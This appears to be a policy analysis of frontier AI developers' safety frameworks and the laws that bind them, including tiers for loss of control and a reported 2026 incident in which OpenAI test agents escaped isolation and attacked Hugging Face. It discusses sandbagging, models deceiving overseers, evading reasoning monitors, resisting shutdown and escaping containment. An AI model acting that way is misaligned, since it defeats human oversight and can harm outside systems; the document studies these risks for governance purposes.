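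OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) adds controls at each stage of a model's life. OpenAI now believes it should train its most capable models without live internet access, and it tests this isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet. "No live internet access" is a good standard because a single successful escape would violate it. A model must also pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from internal use to release.

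A reader has to look elsewhere again to answer the third question. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises information about the safeguards for any major release above the High threshold. For Astra, this information is in the model's system card and in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September. Under the governance framework, OpenAI will also produce a formal model report and decide every six months whether to update the report for its most capable models. Anyone who wants a single log entry for cyber risk must assemble it from two frameworks, several posts and a system card, and check which of them OpenAI has since changed.

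### The same risk at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protection. In version 3.0, a model reached the cyber level if it gave enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm. This threshold describes harm more directly than OpenAI's but is harder to test. An engineer can check whether a model breaks into a protected browser, but estimating expected harm also requires assumptions about who would use the model and how well defenders would respond.

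Version 3.1 adds Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, according to an April 2026 addition to the version 3.0 announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company also says that it applies mitigations before a model reaches a critical level. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels and a stricter security standard called Security Level 2+. It criticises the new governance section as thin and the whole framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little external accountability.

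The main requirement before release is a safety case. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, Google DeepMind may not deploy a model broadly until an internal governance body has reviewed and approved one. This borrows the most important feature of the offshore regimes, that the operator must wait for acceptance, but Google DeepMind both writes and accepts the case. A release to a few selected customers might not need approval, because the requirement applies to broad deployment.

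A duty to write a safety case doesn't specify any controls, so a strict reader would answer no to the first question for the cyber level. A generous reader would say the requirement leads to a yes for each model, because nobody could approve a competent safety case without specific safeguards in it. The published case or a summary of it would settle the disagreement. Readers can look for the status in the model cards and separate framework reports that Google DeepMind publishes with its major models.

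Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, handled cyber risk differently. It listed cyber operations among the capabilities that needed more investigation because neither the threshold nor the required safeguards were yet clear. It promised tests and said the company would consider limiting access to models with advanced cyber abilities. The policy openly described an unsolved problem, but its treatment of cyber risk fails the first question.

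Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, so a cyber safeguard passes the first question only if it is among the company's own commitments. The safeguard's status belongs in a Risk Report. Version 3.4 has rules on the timing, contents and publication of these reports, and on how Anthropic selects external reviewers and what access they get. A regular report is a better counterpart to a hazard log than a system card that appears once.

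### Risks that OpenAI names without requiring a safeguard

OpenAI has the clearest list of unprotected risks because it labels them. Its Preparedness Framework fully tracks only three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A risk qualifies for full tracking if OpenAI can describe a plausible route to severe harm and measure the relevant ability. The harm must also be new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

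Five other abilities are "research categories". Some are too poorly understood to measure rigorously, and others might not cause harm directly but could weaken the safeguards against the tracked risks. The research categories have no High or Critical level, and they have a column headed "Potential response" instead of the safeguard guidelines given for the tracked categories.

| Research category | What the model could do | OpenAI's potential response |
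|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
| Sandbagging | Behave differently in tests, so that the results mislead | Find a way to test that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability |
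| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gain resources | Make it a tracked category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive its overseers or sabotage the controls on it | Require the argument for the safeguards to hold up against the behaviour |
| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone to create a nuclear or radiological threat without detection | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

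OpenAI's commitments for these categories concern research. It will develop its account of each threat, work on better measurements and share summaries where feasible. None of this stops a model from doing harm, so all five categories fail the first question. The potential response to sandbagging would be a reasonable control if OpenAI had promised to use it.

The omission for sandbagging is more serious than the one for nuclear weapons. OpenAI argues that much of the knowledge needed for nuclear weapons is classified and that an attacker would still need fissile material and specialised equipment. Governments already control these, so important barriers don't depend on OpenAI. Sandbagging has no such outside barrier, and it threatens every other entry. OpenAI relies on tests to decide a model's level, so a model that hides its ability could avoid the safeguards for all three tracked risks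 at once. This makes the tests a common point of failure, like the shared sensor on V-101.

#### What the 2026 document did with them

The governance framework partly combines these abilities under a new heading, "loss of control", which has three tiers. At Tier 1, a model can do complex tasks and might deliberately perform slightly worse in a test if told to. At Tier 2, it can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably show whether it is evading human control. One example is a model that gains resources while people are actively trying to stop it.

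Giving the risk a scale is progress, since OpenAI can now say which tier a model has reached. But it calls all the tiers except those for AI self-improvement "exploratory" and says they may change substantially. It does not attach a safeguard to any tier. In a general section, it promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

The lack of a link matters most at the highest tier. OpenAI's 2026 posts rely heavily on monitoring to catch a model that exceeds its authority, but monitoring is by definition no longer dependable for a Tier 3 model, and the governance framework does not name a replacement. An offshore operator whose gas detectors could not detect a particular gas would have to name another control for it.

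The frameworks give even less structure to harmful manipulation, such as election interference. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. The 2026 document includes manipulation again but calls its approach exploratory and describes no tiers. It suggests that measures "such as post-deployment monitoring" may work better than tests before release. This may well be right, because an influence campaign is easier to see across many accounts than in a single answer. However, the suggestion does not specify what the monitoring must detect or how quickly.

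#### A safeguard for a different hazard

OpenAI's framework tracks AI self-improvement, but the only safeguard it requires at the High level is strong security, which is the wrong safeguard for much of the risk. OpenAI fears that progress could eventually become too fast for its oversight to keep up. A model reaches the High level when it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would.

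Security stops outsiders from stealing the model, but it does little to slow OpenAI's own research or to help people check the results. A British assessor applying COMAH criterion 5.1, which calls for a clear link between measures and hazards, would probably ask for more. OpenAI answers that High is an early milestone, by which it should have made significant progress on safety research and operations. It adds that development must halt at Critical until it has set out adequate safeguards. This would be more convincing if the framework specified what progress the company had to demonstrate.

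The controls in OpenAI's later posts partly fill these gaps. Isolated training, monitoring of tool use and reviews between stages all help against a model that tries to escape or sabotage its safeguards. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI said in September that it was working on a framework to codify its new training practices. If the next version ties these controls to the loss-of-control tiers, several answers will change from no to yes.

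### Loss of control at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind first addressed this risk through "instrumental reasoning", meaning a model's ability to work out that deceiving people or gaining power would help it reach a goal. It called this approach exploratory. In September 2025 the company added protocols for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of such models. Version 3.1 of the framework merges misalignment with the section on AI research.

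Covering internal use is important because a model that works against its developer could do harm before any customer sees it. However, the merger means that a model that is mediocre at research but good at deception might not trigger the review if only a high level of research ability does. An assessor should therefore treat deception as a separate scenario and look for the level that covers it. ConductAtlas reports that Google DeepMind acknowledges some of its monitoring tools are still in development, so these count only as planned controls.

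GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the first version of Anthropic's policy paired levels of capability with required mitigations, called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before a model reached the next level. By version 2.2, Anthropic also had to write an "affirmative case" if a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher. In it, the company would identify the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Like Google DeepMind's safety case, this required the company to argue that its controls were adequate but did not specify which controls to use.

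Version 3 mixes several kinds of statement, and a reader who treats them all as promises will overestimate the policy.

| Part of version 3 | What kind of statement it contains | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations for industry-wide safety | What Anthropic thinks all developers should do | Not a safeguard unless Anthropic separately commits to it |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, with grades for progress | A planned control until Anthropic puts it in place |
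| Risk Reports | An account of the risks and the protections against them | Evidence of status if it gives a dated result for a named safeguard |

The description of the roadmap's goals comes from AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, a news summary. The following invented sentences show why the distinction matters:

> Developers of highly capable models should be able to detect sabotage by a model.

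> By the end of next year, we aim to detect sabotage by our models in 95% of tests.

> We will not let a model change our training code unless a monitor that has detected sabotage in 95% of tests reviews each change.

All three concern the same risk, and the second contains a number, but only the third ties a control to the model now in use. The second is still valuable because readers can later check whether the company reached its goal, but missing the goal does not stop the model from working in the meantime.

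Alignment is one of the roadmap's subjects, so at least part of Anthropic's work on loss of control is stated as goals. For those goals, an assessor should answer no to the first question and then look for a separate commitment. A Risk Report can describe an excellent monitor without committing Anthropic to keep it. The answers to the first and third questions then come from different kinds of text, and the assessor should record both.

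### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

METR's survey also lists these four companies' frameworks. The comments here concern the 2025 versions, so a reader should check for newer ones before relying on these comments.

Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but had no category for loss of control. Under it, Meta would not release a model that it rated High risk, and would stop developing one that it rated Critical. Withholding a model is a specific control that is easy to check. The framework was much vaguer about the mitigations that could lower a model's risk enough for Meta to release it.

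Amazon's framework of the same month covered weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Amazon promised not to deploy a model above its thresholds without "appropriate safeguards". The bad entry for V-101 also used the word "appropriate". Microsoft tracked weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. As the SaferAI scores showed, Microsoft described its security measures precisely but gave little evidence that they would be enough.

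xAI's framework of August 2025 had something that the larger companies' texts lacked, a numerical standard for loss of control. It would deploy a model only if the model lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models say things they do not believe when under pressure. The standard passes the second question because a model could fail it. It is also a good example of why a yes to that question is not praise. A model that lies in 49% of such tests would pass, and honesty in a test may reveal little about what a model would do if it had a chance to escape. Even so, critics could attack the figure because xAI had published it.

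### Why developers keep the wording flexible

The companies give several reasons for not fixing their safeguards in advance. OpenAI says that many of the techniques in its appendix need further research and that it wants to tailor safeguards to each risk. Anthropic described its 2025 policy as "proportional, iterative, and exportable", meaning partly that it expected to revise the policy as it learned. AI Productivity reports that Anthropic later found capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, a strict rule tied to it may apply at the wrong time.

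OpenAI also doubts that an AI safety case can yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. In its September guidelines, which The Indian Express quotes, it calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". By November it described them as one of its new processes. The two descriptions are compatible, because a company can start writing safety cases before it can write very good ones.

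Google DeepMind also believes, according to ConductAtlas, that security measures have their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them. If one company protects its weights and another with an equally capable model does not, a thief can steal from the second. This is a stronger reason for common rules than for leaving a company's own measures vague, because good security still protects its own model.

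These reasons justify flexibility about methods better than flexibility about results. Offshore operators can choose their methods but must state a performance standard for whatever they choose. OpenAI could likewise keep its range of safeguards and publish the efficacy threshold that its staff set for each release. The threshold would give attackers little beyond the results OpenAI already publishes, such as the 91.5% refusal rate, though the company might object that it would help them judge how much effort they need. Where a threshold is too sensitive to publish, an outside reviewer could see it and confirm publicly whether the safeguard met it.

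Generous and strict readers disagree mainly about how much to infer. A generous reader treats a duty to choose specific safeguards as if it already named them, and gives credit for practices described in posts. A strict reader wants the safeguard and its standard in a text that will still apply to the next model. The generous reading is often fair for judging Astra alone, but it is less suitable for judging a framework, which is meant to set out what the company will do when the next model is ready and there is pressure to release it.

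### Judgements by developer and risk

In the table below, "disputed" means a strict reader would answer no and a generous one yes. The fourth column lists where to look for the developer's report on a safeguard's status. The table doesn't assess whether those reports are true.

| Developer and risk | Specific safeguard named? | Testable standard stated? | Where status appears | Clause or feature behind the judgement |
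|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, theft of a High or Critical cyber model | Yes | Yes for some controls | System cards and summaries of audits | OpenAI "will require" a list of security practices at High |
| OpenAI, cyber misuse by customers | Disputed | No | Astra's system card and safety overview | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" risk, and the list is illustrative |
| OpenAI, cyberattack by the model itself | Disputed | Disputed | The same documents and the 2026 posts | The framework's list is illustrative, but a post sets 30-minute targets |
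| OpenAI, biological and chemical weapons | Yes for theft, disputed for misuse | Yes for some security controls, no for misuse | System cards | Both kinds of safeguard must meet the "High standard" in the appendix |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement | Yes for theft, no for loss of oversight | Yes for some security controls | System cards | High requires only security controls |
| OpenAI, the five research categories | No | No | Research summaries "where feasible" | The column is headed "Potential response" |
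| OpenAI, loss-of-control tiers | No | No | Model reports and system cards | Most of the scale is "exploratory", with no safeguard tied to a tier |
| OpenAI, harmful manipulation | Disputed | No | Model reports | Measures "such as post-deployment monitoring" |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Disputed | Disputed | Model cards and framework reports | An internal body must approve a safety case before broad deployment |
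| Google DeepMind, loss of control | Disputed | Disputed | Model cards and framework reports | Safety case reviews extend to internal use of models that speed up AI research |
| Anthropic, cyber | No in version 2.2; in version 3.4, only if Anthropic itself commits to one | No in version 2.2; in version 3.4, only with a stated result for that safeguard | Risk Reports | Version 2.2 listed cyber for investigation; version 3 separates commitments from recommendations |
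| Anthropic, alignment goals in the roadmap | No | Yes, if the goal states a measurable result | Published grades and Risk Reports | A goal describes a planned control |
| Meta (2025), cyber | Yes for withholding the model, no for other mitigations | No | Reports published with models | No release at High, no further development at Critical |
| Amazon (2025), cyber | No | No | Reports published with models | No deployment above a threshold without "appropriate safeguards" |
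| Microsoft (2025), theft of weights | Yes | Disputed | Reports published with models | SaferAI gave 75% for definition and 10% for evidence |
| xAI (2025), loss of control | Disputed | Yes, but lenient | Reports published with models | The model must lie in fewer than half of the MASK tests |

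## What obliges a developer to follow its own framework

Suppose a developer has adopted the firmer of the two invented clauses about cyberattacks, which requires the company to have its misuse filter pass an outside test every three months and to suspend public access to the model if the filter fails. The filter fails on a Friday evening, but the managers leave access on until Monday because a rival has just released a new model. Before 2026, the company would mainly have risked embarrassment, because the framework was its own policy. Since 1 January 2026, managers who do this may also be breaking a California law.

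### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

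A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten subjects, and the developer must describe its approach to each. They include the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the mitigations that follow from them, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new text and a justification.

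SB 53 also helps with the third question, whether a safeguard's status is recorded. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular, confidential summaries of any assessment of the risks from internal use. The developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the redacted information for five years.

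A separate rule prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but this exemption does not cover the duty to follow the framework. If the managers had honestly misread their own clause, the company might have a defence for telling the public that it was complying, but it could still owe a penalty for leaving access on.

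SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk limits which parts of a framework are binding. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a hacker directs the model step by step does not obviously fit. The company in the example could therefore argue that its filter against customer misuse is outside the binding part of its framework.

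### Why a vague promise is easier to keep

No authority has to accept a framework before the developer relies on it, and SB 53 sets no minimum safeguard. The attorney general could challenge a framework that ignored one of the ten subjects, but a developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. Offshore operators also write their own rules, but in Australia the regulator can reject vague ones.

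Suppose that two companies use the same filter. The first company's framework has the firmer clause, which sets a limit of 10 usable answers, while the second's promises only "appropriate mitigations". Testers get 11 usable answers from each company's model, and both companies leave their models available. The first company has broken its framework, but the second probably hasn't, and it could have skipped the test. The attorney general therefore has a case only against the first company, even though its promise was more useful.

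The penalty may not be enough to make that company keep its promise, either. If suspending access would cost $5 million a day, the maximum penalty for one violation equals less than five hours of lost revenue:

$1 million ÷ $5 million × 24 hours = 4.8 hours

SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations, so a court might treat each day as a separate one. Even then, the penalty for two days would be at most $2 million, while two days of suspension would cost $10 million. The Australian Government set its offshore penalties so that companies wouldn't find it cheaper to break the rules than to comply, and NOPSEMA can also stop the work.

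In its findings, the legislature describes its aim as more transparency and says that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. It did not set out to regulate safeguards directly. Starting with transparency is a reasonable first step if nobody yet knows which safeguards work best, because outsiders can check a published promise.

Employees may be best placed to check whether a developer follows its framework, because SB 53 doesn't provide for inspections. A developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. An engineer on the safety team who knew that the filter had failed on Friday could use either route, but would have more to report if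 the framework set a pass mark.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cyber capability. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but was applying the rating as a precaution and "activating the associated safeguards". Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rules out releasing a High model before such safeguards are in place.

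The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of breaking the framework and therefore SB 53. The group claimed that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without the required safeguards against misalignment, which should stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It did not question the filters against misuse by customers, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

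OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone over extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the system card. It relied on indirect tests and the opinions of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, to judge that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

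Both sides can cite the framework. At the High level, it requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use, with no condition about autonomy, which favours the Midas Project. But it also lists long-range autonomy as a research category, where the potential response is to require a report on such safeguards if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category. That response would add little if every High model needed the safeguards anyway, so OpenAI's reading is not absurd. The Midas Project still has the better argument, because a plain requirement should outweigh an inference from a list of responses that OpenAI might adopt.

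Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, which it acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. A cautious developer that cannot measure an ability would assume the model has it, as OpenAI did for cyber capability in the same system card.

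OpenAI could have prevented the argument over wording by including either of these invented sentences in the framework:

> These safeguards apply to every model rated High in cyber capability.

> These safeguards apply to a model rated High in cyber capability only if it also completes at least half of our eight-hour tasks without help.

The second would require less of OpenAI, but an outsider could check whether the company had followed it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, denied that the original wording was ambiguous and criticized OpenAI for not updating its framework before the release. A system card is a poor place for such a clarification, because the company writes it for a model it has already decided to release.

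The complaint remains an allegation, since no public ruling has settled the dispute and no penalty appears to have followed. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it does not violate the plan or lie about it.

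### Why California sued OpenAI under other laws

California sued OpenAI after the company's agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The complaint, filed on 16 November 2026, contains two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). One, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, includes an allegation that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing. The other is that unsafe testing created a public nuisance. Press accounts of the complaint do not mention SB 53, although the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes.

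The older laws offer a remedy that the penalty section of SB 53 lacks. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. The state is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. It says that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be small:

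80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

The state may count violations differently, but a court order would probably matter more to OpenAI than this sum. Under these laws, the state can also argue that the testing was unsafe or the public statements misleading, even if every relevant clause in the framework was too vague to break. As with Britain's general duty for chemical sites, the disadvantage is that nobody knows exactly what the law requires until a court decides.

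No court has yet ruled on the claims. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards since July. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models in a flawed environment despite knowing the models were dangerous.

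OpenAI also has a binding agreement with California, which Attorney General Rob Bonta signed when he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025. It included security commitments, among them an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The source is Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summarising a Politico article. Such an agreement can be more specific than a general law, but it binds only the company that signed it.

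### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could not have reduced this general duty by writing a vague framework. The amendment replaced the duty with text modelled on SB 53. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

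The amended text still goes further than California's in some respects. The version published by the New York State Senate requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten subjects. The attorney general could cite that phrase against a framework that promised only "appropriate mitigations". Developers must also report a critical incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

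New York will also have a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with this office. The statement covers ownership and contact details, not safeguards. The office's power to make rules may matter more. For example, the office may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks, although the Act gives it no power to reject them.

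Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, closely follows the other two laws but adds an annual audit by an independent third party, so that someone outside the company checks compliance. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audits start a year later, and Wilson Sonsini (2026) appears to give the same later date for the framework duty. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

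An audit is a strong check on precise promises but a weak one on vague ones. Under the firmer clause on misuse, an auditor could find the 11 usable answers in the test record and confirm from the access logs that the model stayed available over the weekend. If the clause required only "appropriate mitigations", the auditor would have to either decide what is appropriate or just confirm that the company had some mitigations.

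The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as offshore companies in Britain do with their verifiers, so a regulator needs to check the quality of the audit. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Act sets rules on the auditor's access to information and on publishing the results. Published results would let readers see whether an auditor traced each safeguard to a test or only read the company's policies.

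### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator more power over the developer. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission has had the power to fine these developers since 2 August 2026.

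The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties. A developer that doesn't sign has to show by other adequate means that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

Under that chapter, a developer must set acceptance criteria for each systemic risk and explain them in its framework. The criteria include tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not yet reached, and a safety margin for errors in testing. The developer may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Its mitigations must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaks. The developer explains its decision in a model report, which it sends to the Commission's AI Office, normally by the time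 it releases the model. It also sends the AI Office its framework.

A developer doesn't need the AI Office to accept either document before release, and it writes its own acceptance criteria. In this respect, the Code is weaker than Australia's offshore regime. It is closer to the British regime for chemical sites, because the legal duty is to reduce the risk and the document is evidence of how the developer has done so. A vague framework protects a developer less under the Code than in California, because the Commission can ask whether the developer has reduced the risk.

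The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal for a company with a turnover of €500 million:

0.03 × €500 million = €15 million

For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. A fine near that level would be hard to dismiss as a business expense, but the Commission has had the power to impose such fines for only a few months, and it is not yet clear how readily it will do so.

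### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, together with OpenAI's president, signed an accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the accord as a "statement of principles" under which the companies will voluntarily maintain "robust internal controls".

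The accord fails the fourth question because it is voluntary and a company that ignores it faces no stated penalty. A state could perhaps sue a company for falsely claiming to follow the accord, but the suit would be over the false claim. "Robust internal controls" would also fail the first two questions, since the phrase does not identify a control or a pass mark.

A binding federal law would have a larger effect, and could either strengthen the duty to follow a framework or remove it. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that some members of Congress want independent security audits of the most powerful models. But Trump has tried to block state laws on AI safety, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

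| Rule | Start | Main source of pressure on the developer | Maximum penalty | Enforcement by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Duty to follow its published framework | $1 million per violation | One public complaint, with no announced penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The same duty, with more detail and a dedicated office | $1 million, then $3 million | Not yet in force |
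| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 | The same duty, with an annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Duty to reduce systemic risk, and a regulator that can restrict a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Power to fine is only months old |
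| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Public promise | None | Not enforceable |

### The power to change the promise

A developer that finds a clause inconvenient can also amend it. SB 53 requires it to publish a justification, but nobody has to accept that justification. The developer may publish the change up to 30 days after making it, so the public could be reading an old version until then. An Australian offshore operator that wants to remove a critical control permanently must submit a revised safety case, which the regulator can reject.

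#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a major change of this kind in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

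Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace of AI development, and the world could end up less safe. The ambiguity of its capability thresholds also made it harder to say when a pause should begin. The first argument is partly convincing, because a pause by one company does little to reduce the total risk if an equally capable and less careful rival takes its customers.

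But a rival catching up does not reduce the risk from Anthropic's own model. The exception also applies when competition is closest and the company would be most tempted to skip a safeguard. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic reverse the change and "restore credibility of commitments". The same assessment praises the company's comparatively detailed framework and its commitments to third-party audits, so it is not hostile to the policy in general.

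SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic made this change, but it may not have covered the pledge. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the California law and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. A company can put its most ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and its legal obligations in a separate document. An assessor answering the fourth question should therefore find out which document the developer published to comply with the law and check that it includes the safeguard.

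#### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*, the company said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out in the framework, much of which dates from 2023. OpenAI said the attack on Hugging Face was not its only reason for the rewrite.

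OpenAI changed its practices without waiting for a new version of its framework. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes stricter isolation of the systems that run models, continuous security testing, and multi-stage monitoring. But the April 2025 version of the framework, which OpenAI used to classify Astra, appears to remain in force.

This leaves some of OpenAI's strongest safeguards in a weak legal position. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, so a company short of computing power would have a reason to reduce it. If OpenAI describes the monitoring only in posts, it could cut back without amending its framework or publishing a justification, provided that it did not mislead anyone about the change. If OpenAI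 writes the monitoring into the document that it uses to comply with SB 53, dropping it without an amendment would be a violation.

The rewrite could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards either more or less binding. When the new version appears, readers can compare it with the 2025 text clause by clause. The duty to halt development at the Critical level deserves particular attention because it is among the firmest promises in the old framework and Astra has already reached that level. If OpenAI has removed or weakened that duty, the company should explain in its published justification what will replace it.

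## Whether written safeguards are in place and working

California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, but someone first has to find out whether the safeguard worked. Outsiders can't inspect an AI safeguard directly, as an inspector can check the tag on V-101's relief valve, so the evidence has to come from system cards, risk reports, companies' published incident reports, and the work of outside bodies. System cards are the easiest to find, but they cover released models. One of the best-documented AI safeguard failures of 2026 mainly involved a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

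### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, able to take actions with software tools, and were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. Some escaped, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, compromising parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

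OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives enough detail to ask the four questions about one hazard, an agent under test that reaches external systems.

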